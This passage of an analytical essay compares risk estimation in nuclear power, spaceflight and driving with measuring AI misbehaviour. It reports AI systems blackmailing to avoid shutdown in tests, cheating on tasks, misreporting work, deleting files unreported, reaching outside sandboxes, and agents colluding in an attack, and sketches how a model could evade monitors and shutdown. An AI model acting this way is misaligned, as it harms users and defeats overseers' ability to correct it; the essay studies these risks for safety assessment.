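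For AI, the problem applies only to catastrophes that leave no observers. People might well survive a loss of control and know it had happened, and most near misses leave many witnesses.

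## How nuclear power, spaceflight and road transport add up risk

Engineers in other fields have long had to estimate the risk of disasters that had rarely or never happened. They do this by modeling how a disaster could happen, studying near misses or counting milder accidents. Some of their forecasts were wrong by a factor of four and others by a factor of ten thousand.

| Field | Event | Exposure | How analysts estimate failures they have not seen |
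|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | Reactor-year | Diagrams of possible failures, scored near misses |
| Crewed spaceflight | Loss of the crew | Flight | Diagrams of possible failures, revised after accidents |
| Road transport | Death or injury | Mile | Counts of milder crashes |
| Aviation | Catastrophic failure | Flight-hour | Failure rates of parts, combined by calculation |

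### Building a disaster out of smaller failures

Nuclear engineers get most of their figures from probabilistic risk assessment, a method for working out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. Boyer (2017), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, traces the method to Boeing and Bell Labs, which analysed launch systems for nuclear weapons around 1960. NASA tried it during the Apollo programme and then largely gave it up. The nuclear industry adopted it for the Reactor Safety Study of the mid-1970s, the first full modern assessment.

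An assessment combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. A fault tree starts from the failure of one safeguard and works back to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. Analysts use each part's history, or records of similar parts, to estimate how often it fails, then combine the estimates.

Here is a single branch with invented numbers. A reactor loses its outside electricity supply 0.03 times a year. Two diesel generators should then start, and each fails to do so 2 percent of the time. If neither starts, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core, but it fails 10 percent of the time. If all these failures are independent, the core damage frequency from this branch is

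0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 1.2 in a million per reactor-year

A full assessment adds up the risk from many such branches. Analysts can estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown without waiting for one, because generators and pumps fail often enough to measure their failure rates.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the generators fail independently. Bad fuel or a mistake in a maintenance manual can disable both at once. Boyer accounts for this by assuming that a fixed share of a part's failures, 4.7 percent for parts that have to start on demand, disables every similar part in the group. In the example, this adds 0.047 × 0.02, or 0.00094, to the 0.0004 chance that both generators fail. The frequency of core damage rises from 1.2 to 4.0 in a million, and most of it now comes from shared causes.

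Safeguards of different kinds can also depend on the same part. In Boyer's example of a spacecraft with a leaking fuel line, one controller both detects the leak and closes the valves that isolate it, so a broken controller disables two safeguards that look separate on the event tree. Analysts can account for a dependency like this exactly if they know about it.

### A dangerous week

A plant's risk changes from day to day as equipment breaks or goes out for maintenance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges such temporary changes by multiplying the extra core damage frequency by the time it lasts. Suppose a repair raises the frequency from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for seven days. The extra frequency is 9 in 100,000 a year, so the repair adds

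0.00009 × 7/365 = 1.7 in a million

to the probability of core damage. That is about as much risk as the plant normally runs in two months.

Under a rule that limited only the rate, this week would count as very dangerous, because the rate is ten times its normal level. A fault that doubled the rate would count as far less dangerous, but if it lasted a year it would add 10 in a million, nearly six times as much as the repair. Monthly caps on AI risk are incomplete for the same reason, since they limit the rate but not the total. Nuclear regulators can calculate the total because they know roughly how long a repair will take and what the risk will be afterwards.

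Very short lapses add little risk, even when they are alarming. In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while the matching backup equipment was out for maintenance, which disabled one of the plant's emergency cooling functions for four minutes. Inspectors judged the lapse to be of very low significance. Four minutes is less than eight millionths of a year, so the core damage frequency would have had to exceed 0.13 a year during the lapse to add a one-in-a-million chance of core damage.

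### Scoring near misses

Since 1979, the NRC has also searched operating records for near misses, which it calls accident sequence precursors. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives two ways to score them. For an event such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. For a safeguard that was broken but not needed at the time, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

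Both scores come from the same trees, and the core is undamaged in both of the following examples. If the invented plant loses outside power, the 0.03 drops out of the calculation because that failure has already happened. The score is the chance that the generators and the pump all fail, which is 0.00134 × 0.10, or 134 in a million. If one generator is broken for 94 days, the other generator and the pump are the only protection left. The core damage frequency is then 60 in a million a year, which is 56 more than usual, and the score is that increase over 94 days, 56 × 94/365, or about 14 in a million.

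*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how analysts apply this to real plants. In 2024 they received 165 event reports, screened out 141 and analysed the remaining 24. Nine events were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth that no plant had reported. Most of the ten involved emergency diesel generators. Some generators had been unable to perform their function for more than three months before anyone found the fault, which shows how much of the risk comes from equipment that stands idle.

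An event can count as a precursor even if nobody broke a rule. When generators failed at the two Sequoyah units in 2023, the NRC eventually decided that no deficient performance by the plant's operator had caused the failure. Analysts still scored the failure at 10 in a million for one unit and 5 in a million for the other. It is sensible to score risk separately from blame, because companies have strong reasons to dispute blame and the reactor is equally exposed whoever is at fault.

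The usual threshold for a broken safeguard is one in a million. For events such as a loss of power, the threshold can be higher and depends on the plant. A transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 scored 6 in a million but didn't count as a precursor, because the threshold there was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at one of the South Texas reactors scored 4 in a million and did count. The number of precursors is therefore a rather poor measure of risk, even before considering their severity.

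Total risk depends far more on how severe the precursors are than on how many there are. Analysts found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the risk from all 74. On average, each of those two carried 67 times as much risk as each of the others. If plants had avoided half of the 72 smaller precursors, the count would have fallen by 49 percent but the total risk by only about 17 percent.

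Hunter finds no statistically significant increase in precursors over the decade and concludes that plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because with so few events, risk can rise a good deal before a test detects it. Plants had 16 precursors involving diesel generators in the last three years, which ties the record for a three-year period, yet the ten-year trend in such failures was not statistically significant. Hunter tested nine groups of precursors and found one significant trend, a decrease at boiling-water reactors, but nine tests have a fair chance of producing one such result even if the underlying rates haven't changed.

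### The forecast for reactors and the record

The Reactor Safety Study expected a US reactor to suffer a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compare this with the world's experience. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the forecast. (They count Fukushima once, although it involved more than one reactor.)

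If the forecast had been right for reactors everywhere, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more about 4 percent. The forecast was therefore probably too low, but three accidents are too few to show precisely by how much. The first two occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the forecast, but ending the count just after an accident tends to make the rate look high.

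The causes of the accidents are stronger evidence against the forecast than the number of accidents. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked the instruments to diagnose the accident, a problem the study had left out of its estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Only Fukushima resulted from a kind of failure that analysts already knew about, and counting it alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the forecast. The study seems to have estimated the risk from the failures it modelled reasonably well, but missed about as much risk, or more, from other failures.

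Operating experience alone can't confirm the much lower frequencies in modern assessments. By the rule of three, showing that core damage happens less than once in 100,000 reactor-years would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, twenty times what the world had accumulated by 2012. Regulators therefore rely on fault and event trees for figures this low.

### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

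NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a Florida Today report that, before the first accident, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight and engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. At the managers' estimate, NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in 274 years of daily launches.

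Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, went back and estimated what the risk had really been. Hamlin started from NASA's latest risk model, which included everything learned in thirty years of flying, and changed it to match the Shuttle as it was at important points in the programme. Boyer charts the resulting odds, and Benjamin and colleagues name the flights at which they changed. Applying each estimate until the next one gives:

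| Flights | Chance of losing the crew, per flight | Expected losses over these flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 in 12 | 0.33 |
| 5–25 | 1 in 10 | 2.10 |
| 26–27 | 1 in 17 | 0.12 |
| 28–46 | 1 in 21 | 0.90 |
| 47–88 | 1 in 36 to 1 in 38 | 1.16 |
| 89–95 | 1 in 21 | 0.33 |
| 96–113 | 1 in 47 | 0.38 |
| 114–135 | 1 in 73 to 1 in 90 | 0.29 |

The first 25 flights, which ended with the Challenger accident, made up 19 percent of all flights but 43 percent of the total risk. Florida Today reported slightly higher early odds, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights, which would barely change that share. Risk was concentrated in the early flights, although more than half of the total came later. On these estimates, the chance of losing at least one crew in the first 25 flights was about 92 percent.

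The 24 successful flights before Challenger could rule out only a risk above about 12 percent per flight, so the risk could still have been 10 percent, but they made people more confident anyway. According to Benjamin and colleagues, engineers knew before the Challenger and Columbia accidents that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets could fail in the cold and that falling foam could damage the Shuttle. NASA underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier flights had succeeded and because nobody had adequately checked the models used to predict the damage.

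Benjamin and colleagues also estimate how accurate a thorough assessment could have been without that hindsight, by removing from Hamlin's estimates what NASA learned from the two accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what such an assessment would have found. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times the assessed risk. A thorough assessment would thus have been far more accurate than the managers' guess but would still have greatly underestimated the risk.

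Analysts' forecasts varied widely. In 1982 one company used engineering judgment to put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later, an analyst who relied more on data from past failures estimated 1 in 35, which was only three or four times lower than Hamlin's estimate. NASA estimated 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998.

According to the hindsight estimates, flying on the Shuttle became considerably more dangerous in the three years between the last two forecasts, although the forecasts implied that it had become 44 percent safer. NASA had stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive, and more debris began to hit the Shuttle during launch. This raised the total risk by about 80 percent. The 1998 assessment could hardly have shown the increase, because analysts did not yet understand how dangerous the debris was.

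Some of NASA's own decisions also made the Shuttle more dangerous. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a follow-up to Hamlin's work that focuses on the increases in risk, mentions that NASA disabled the ejection seats and used safety margin to gain performance. An engine upgrade raised the risk by accident. A tracker that counted only safety improvements would have missed all of these increases.

Hamlin's hindsight estimates add up to an expected five to six lost crews, but NASA lost two. If the estimates were right and the flights independent, the chance of losing two or fewer was only about 7 percent. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may overstate the early danger. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because further accidents would have led NASA to fix the faults sooner or end the programme. NASA has been too pessimistic before. During Apollo, one forecast was that thirty astronauts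 would die for every three who returned safely, but the programme lost nobody in space.

### Why failures make machines safer

Many machines become more reliable as engineers find and repair their faults. The engineer James Duane noticed that for electrical power and aircraft systems the total number of failures, N, tends to follow a simple curve:

N(t) = a × t^b

t is the accumulated running time, a sets the scale, and b is below 1 if the machine is improving. The current failure rate is b × N ÷ t. The Crow–AMSAA model, developed for the US Army, uses the same curve but treats failures as random events, so analysts can state how uncertain the result is.

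If a prototype fails ten times in its first 100 hours and b is 0.5, it should have failed about 32 times by 1,000 hours, instead of the 100 times expected without repairs. Its failure rate will have dropped from 0.05 to 0.016 an hour. Each further halving of the rate takes three times as many hours as the prototype has already run. In Duane's data, new systems failed up to 12 times as often as mature ones. In the Army's data, which covered helicopters, missiles and radar, they failed up to 6 times as often.

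Rockets show the same improvement. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999. About 28 percent of each system's first few launches failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches. For the systems they studied in detail, the chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights.

They also fitted a curve of this kind to the Shuttle. It implies that the risk fell by about a third over the first 25 flights, while Hamlin's estimates rise slightly, from 1 in 12 to 1 in 10. Hamlin finds that the risk fell in steps, mainly after the accidents. It hardly improved before Challenger because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 percent.

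The two accounts differ less than they seem. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the improvement in rockets to the policy of fixing each fault as soon as it causes a failure. When an uncrewed rocket fails in a third of its launches, its engineers learn something every few months. The Shuttle was much safer than that, so its worst faults stayed hidden for years, and successful flights did nothing to remove them. A smooth curve is therefore a good summary of the many small repairs to uncrewed rockets, but a bad summary of the Shuttle's two large ones.

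A new design can benefit from what engineers learned from an earlier one. The US Delta rocket grew out of Thor, which had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Delta's engineers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, and by Delta's first flight most of the hidden faults behind Thor's early failures were gone. This gives some reason to hope that safety work on one AI model will protect the next, although Delta's engineers knew which parts had failed and why.

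### Miles and hours without an accident

Road safety hardly needs such models for ordinary cars, because people drive so much that direct counts are precise, but a new driverless system has no such record. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to cover about 300 million miles without one before anyone could be 95 percent confident that it was at least as safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument for the research organisation RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a slightly higher death rate for human drivers to get 275 million miles. Covering that distance would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years.

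Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. If the fleet were 20 percent safer than human drivers, it would have to drive more than 5 billion miles before the difference clearly stood out from chance. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 fatal accidents and the fleet about 43.

Milder crashes provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. If injury crashes are a hundred times as common as fatal ones, the same 20 percent difference becomes clear after about 54 million miles. This is why Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes comparisons for injuries and airbag deployments. These comparisons are good evidence about the crashes they cover, but to extend them to deaths, we have to assume that a driverless car's injury crashes are fatal about as often as a human driver's, and that the human benchmark comes from similar roads. Waymo also changes its software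 as the miles accumulate, so the total covers several versions of it.

No test could confirm aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 330 years to fly a billion hours, and about 1,000 years to fly the three billion failure-free hours that the rule of three requires for 95% confidence.

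The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in 1993 why this matters so much for software. Suppose a tester begins with no idea of a program's failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another x hours without one is

t ÷ (t + x)

A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failure therefore has only a 50% chance of running another 10,000 hours without one, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of running a billion.

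Testers usually know something in advance, which can justify much stronger claims, but those claims then depend mostly on the prior knowledge. Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that a program meets the aviation limit and sees a 1 percent chance that it contains a fault that causes a failure every 100,000 hours on average. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of the fault has dropped only to 0.9 percent. The expected failure rate is still about 90 times the limit, and almost all of it comes from that 0.9 percent chance. Inspecting the code further might well reduce that chance faster than more testing.

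Reliability growth is too slow to solve the problem. If the prototype described earlier kept improving along Duane's curve, it would take almost 30 trillion years to reach the aviation limit.

Engineers therefore calculate such figures by multiplying probabilities. If a system fails only when all three of its valves fail, and each valve fails independently once in 1,000 uses, the chance of system failure is one in a billion. Boyer adds a shared cause at the 4.7 percent rate, which raises the chance to 47 in a million, or 47,000 times as high. A more detailed method lowers it to 26 in a million. Nobody can check the product by testing, so the claim is only as good as the evidence that the safeguards have no common weakness.

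### What carries over to AI

All these ways of adding up risk require many similar units. AI has them for minor failures, since companies run huge numbers of copies of a model and researchers can repeat a test thousands of times. But the copies are much less independent than reactors or cars, because they share all their weights, whereas two generators of the same make share only some of their faults. If training has given every copy the same dangerous goal, a million copies should be counted as closer to one unit than to a million.

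Designs also have to stay the same long enough for the record to apply to them. The Shuttle's risk changed more than a dozen times in its thirty years of flight. AI developers replace their leading models within months and give them new tools and permissions in between. A clean record for last year's model is useful if its successor shares the features that affect failure, as Delta did with Thor, but AI developers understand much less than rocket engineers about which features those are.

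Assessors could draw an event tree for a loss of control. A model would have to form a dangerous plan, get past the monitors, obtain access it should not have, and keep operating after people tried to shut it down. Assessors can test some of these steps, but multiplying the probabilities of all the steps together is difficult because a capable model with bad intentions, unlike a failing pump, might hold back until several safeguards were weak at once.

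The tree would also omit some risks, as the trees for reactors and the Shuttle did. Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin for missed or underrated dangers. They found that the initial risk was about equal to the known risk for Delta, three times as high for Atlas, five times for the Shuttle and ten times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure. New technology, complicated interactions between parts and tight schedules all tend to increase this ratio. AI has all three, so a factor near the top of the range seems more reasonable than one near the bottom. With a factor of ten, the calculated risk would have to fall to 0.1 percent a month before an assessor could say that a company met a 1 percent limit. Even ten may be too low, since all these factors come from machines that don't act against their operators.

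AI differs most from the other fields in what happens after an accident. NASA could investigate Challenger, redesign the boosters and fly again. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry returned to the Reactor Safety Study and found that it helped explain the accident. A loss of control over AI is defined as irreversible, so no one could make equivalent repairs afterward. Smaller AI incidents do allow such repairs and could serve as precursors. To score one as the NRC does, though, analysts would need to know how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail, a probability that for a diesel generator comes from decades of records.

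## Rates of misbehaviour in AI systems as a measure of risk

Researchers don't have decades of records on how AI safeguards fail, but they can run a model thousands of times and count how often it misbehaves. On some tests, this rate has fallen steeply since early 2025. The drop makes people safer only if it outweighs any growth in the use of AI and in the damage each failure can do.

### How researchers count misbehaviour

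Automated auditing uses three AI models. Researchers give the first, the auditor, a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor simulates the scenario and tries to get a second model, the target, to misbehave. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

In January 2026 Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called the rate of misbehaviour the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. Leike had been nervous in early 2025, when several new models cheated on coding tests or deceived people. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better in audits than Anthropic's models from May, and that Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved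 over roughly the same period. Serious misconduct by agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, fell to "essentially 0" in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic had written training data specifically to stop that misconduct, so the result is good evidence that a company can fix a fault it has found, but weaker evidence about faults it hasn't looked for. Leike also warns that with superhuman models, researchers would be trying to raise a score on a test they couldn't inspect or fully trust.

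Auditors test models in scenarios chosen to provoke misbehaviour, so an audit score isn't the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5 percent of scenarios in which it faces shutdown, and one real conversation in a million involves such a threat. The rate in use is then one in 20 million, which is still 50 harmful events a day at a billion conversations a day. Auditors can estimate the 5 percent, but estimating how often the situation arises requires studying real use.

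Errors by the judge matter more as models improve. If a judge catches 80 percent of cheating and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs, it will report a cheating rate of 1.8 percent for a model that cheats in 1 percent of runs. If the true rate then falls tenfold, to 0.1 percent, the reported rate falls only to 1.1 percent. Missed cheating is more dangerous than false flags, because if models get better at making bad work look good, the reported rate can fall while the true rate stays the same.

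Models that suspect a test may behave differently from how they would in real use, which makes all such scores less reliable.

### Results from the second half of 2026

The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests in December 2026. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates among 20 models ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

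Every model faces the same scenarios, so comparisons within this test are fairly informative. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. The 95 percent interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, though, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so even if the figure for Opus 5 were exact, the improvement could be anywhere from about twofold to twelvefold. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating occurred in. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, the same as a model that cheated in 4 percent of runs of every scenario. The first model would be far more dangerous if a million copies encountered that one situation on the same day.

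Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The company deliberately weakens the sandbox and counts how often a model uses files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, which is less than a twelfth of Mythos 5's rate.

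In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a less encouraging study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It covers hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden code within set rules. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules prohibited. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that the way a company trains a model has a large influence on cheating. Its figures are lower bounds, because the automated monitor that read the runs probably missed some cases. Asking the models would not have reliably identified those cases, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked.

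### Why the results don't form one trend

Misbehaviour rates from different tests do not form a single trend over time, because one model's rate can vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 misbehaved in 3.3 percent of scenarios in Anthropic's sandbox test and 4.1 percent of runs in Gray Swan's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 percent of the time on a third benchmark, still in development. That rate is about nine times the one in Anthropic's test.

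Results from Gray Swan's test and peralice's benchmark can't be joined into one record, because no single conversion factor could make them agree. Readings from two thermometers can be joined if the thermometers always differ by the same amount, but the gap between these tests varies by model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test, while on peralice's benchmark Fable 5.2 cheats about 10 percent of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5.

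Misbehaviour rates also use different denominators. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. On average, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but only 26.1 percent honestly. Cheating therefore accounts for 37 percent of the passes, or 15 percent of all attempts. Two earlier audits, which Kouremetis cites for comparison, found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. Much of the difference between these figures may come from what each audit counted and how thoroughly it checked for cheating, so the sharp rise they show when ordered by date may overstate any real increase.

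The same problem affects safety tests in general. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in the same order. Agreement was often weak for safety concepts. Benchmarks with a similar format sometimes agreed better than benchmarks with the same subject. Desai and colleagues point out that two tests of one concept can disagree because they use different but reasonable definitions of it, so weak agreement doesn't show that either is wrong. But one test can't replace the other in a time series.

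To measure a usable trend, testers need to apply the same scenarios, judge and counting method to old and new models. Even then, developers may train on the scenarios once they know them, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. The scenarios may also become too easy or too unrealistic. Statisticians who track consumer prices face a similar problem when products change, so they run the old and new baskets side by side for a while. Testers could do the same with two versions of a benchmark if the old models are still available.

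### Safety scores that track capability

A steady trend on one good test can still mislead if the score rises whenever models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the practice of presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety.

They first gave each model a capability score, using the single factor that explained most of the variation across a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely the ranking of models on each safety test matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to score worse on safety. These are some of the results for chat models:

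| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a company could improve its score on them simply by training a larger model. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with either the capability score or one another, depending on how one reads the figure.

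Users benefit when a more capable model gives fewer false answers, whatever the cause. But when a safety score is highly correlated with capability, evaluators can't tell from the score what safety research contributed. When the correlation is negative, the score could get worse as models gain dangerous knowledge, even if a safeguard works well. To isolate the effect of the research, evaluators could compare each model's safety score with the typical score for models of similar capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and look for measures that don't depend on capability.

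*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and found that the rankings differed considerably from one benchmark to another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks but last on a test of recognising harmless behaviour. Its top ranking may partly reflect limited capability, because that benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Such a model could therefore look more dangerous after an upgrade, even if it were no more inclined to attempt harmful tasks.

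Wang and colleagues also found no consistent link between capability and safety. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. When they expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, though the change may be due to chance. Models with similar capability differed in safety by developer, which fits AISI's conclusion about training. Safetywashing therefore seems a smaller concern for cheating and misconduct by agents than for tests of knowledge.

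The newer worry is that a single score may combine several different tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, a well-known test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and finds that several tendencies predict the results much better than one, so a rise in the total score could come from any of them. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly established that safety tests disagree, without working out which parts of the tests' design caused it.

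### From a rate to a risk

Even a perfect misbehaviour rate is only one of three quantities needed to estimate the harm:

expected harm per month = rate × use × severity

Here the rate is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves, use is the number of runs per month, and severity is the average harm when it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs and people run it 10 million times a month, so it misbehaves 100,000 times. Its successor misbehaves in 0.1 percent of runs, but people run it 500 million times a month, so it misbehaves 500,000 times. If severity also doubles because the successor has access to more important systems, total harm rises tenfold. To keep harm level, the rate would have had to fall a hundredfold, because use grew fiftyfold and severity doubled.

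If use grows because more people have the model, rather than because each person uses it more, each user may be safer than before even though the total number of events rises. That is an improvement for harms that affect one user, such as a lost file, but the total matters more for a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

For a catastrophe, average severity is a poor guide, because almost all events do little harm and a tiny share could do enormous harm. It is better to replace severity with the chance, c, that an act of misbehaviour leads to catastrophe. This gives a hazard rate:

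λ = use × rate × c

With 500,000 events a month, staying under the proposed cap of 1 percent a month requires c to be below one in 50 million. Tests of misbehaviour do not measure c directly, and c probably rises as models become more capable and companies give them more access. AISI similarly says that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

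The formula also assumes that events are separate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. A test that scored each run separately would count 700 cases of misbehaviour, whereas an insurer would count one incident. Neither count measures the danger well, because the agents together reached goals that none could have reached alone. When agents cooperate, doubling their number can more than double the harm.

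### Whether alignment is keeping up with the stakes

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wrote *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* in March 2026, thinks the stakes are rising faster than alignment is improving, so he is less optimistic than Leike. If the product of use and severity doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, and the rate of misbehaviour would have to fall by 87.5 percent a year to offset that growth. The rate in Anthropic's sandbox test fell by more than that, from 39 to 3.1 percent. But the test covers one kind of misbehaviour in one company's models, and nobody knows whether other kinds fell as much.

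How far the rate has to fall also matters. In Transformer's article, the AI researcher Stuart Russell says companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. Making a system a million times safer would take six successive tenfold improvements.

One of Barak's reasons for hope now looks weaker. Barak thought that people could no longer supervise models reliably at scale, but that models could monitor one another because they showed little sign of scheming or collusion. In the attack on Hugging Face four months later, large numbers of agents cooperated to game a test, against the wishes of the people running them. Barak's argument still has some force, because cooperating to game a test is different from a monitor covering for the model it watches.

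Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the measured improvement matches what users get. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Greenblatt's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long, difficult tasks, the models often oversold their work, skipped the hard parts and claimed to have finished. Anthropic's reports had led Greenblatt to expect much better. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to its measures, but also admits to using the models in unusual ways that make such problems more common.

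Greenblatt's most important observation for tracking progress is that when one AI system reviewed another's work, its verdict sometimes had surprisingly little to do with how much the other had achieved. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for. If this is common, automated scores are least reliable on the hardest tasks, including safety research.

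Leike and Greenblatt disagree less than their titles suggest, because they largely describe different tasks. Leike's audits test whether a model does something clearly harmful under pressure, while Greenblatt mostly complains about sloppy and misleading work. Greenblatt also expected progress, giving about a 70 percent chance that the problems would be much smaller within a year on similar work, and about a 45 percent chance that they would be almost gone. The fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test slightly supports that forecast. However, Greenblatt thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what good work looks like. No cheating rate published so far covers such tasks well, because a judge has to know the right answer.

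### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A typical test contains hundreds or thousands of questions, while companies' models answer billions a day. A failure that never appears in the test may therefore happen many times in use. If a model has no failures on 1,000 questions, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more out of the same questions. A model's answers vary, so a question that produces a refusal today may produce a harmful answer tomorrow. The researchers estimate the probability that each question produces the bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. Most of the danger usually comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and these follow a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that only one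 question in n exceeds, then for large n it is roughly

Q(n) = e^(−a × n^(−k))

where a and k are constants. The researchers fit the constants to the ten riskiest questions in the test and use the formula to forecast how bad the worst question will be among many more. Here is an invented example, in which the number of zeros in the odds halves at each of the first few steps:

| One question in | Has at least this chance of producing the behaviour | Source |
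|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | Test of 1,000 questions |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test of 1,000 questions |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Test of 1,000 questions |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3 | Forecast |

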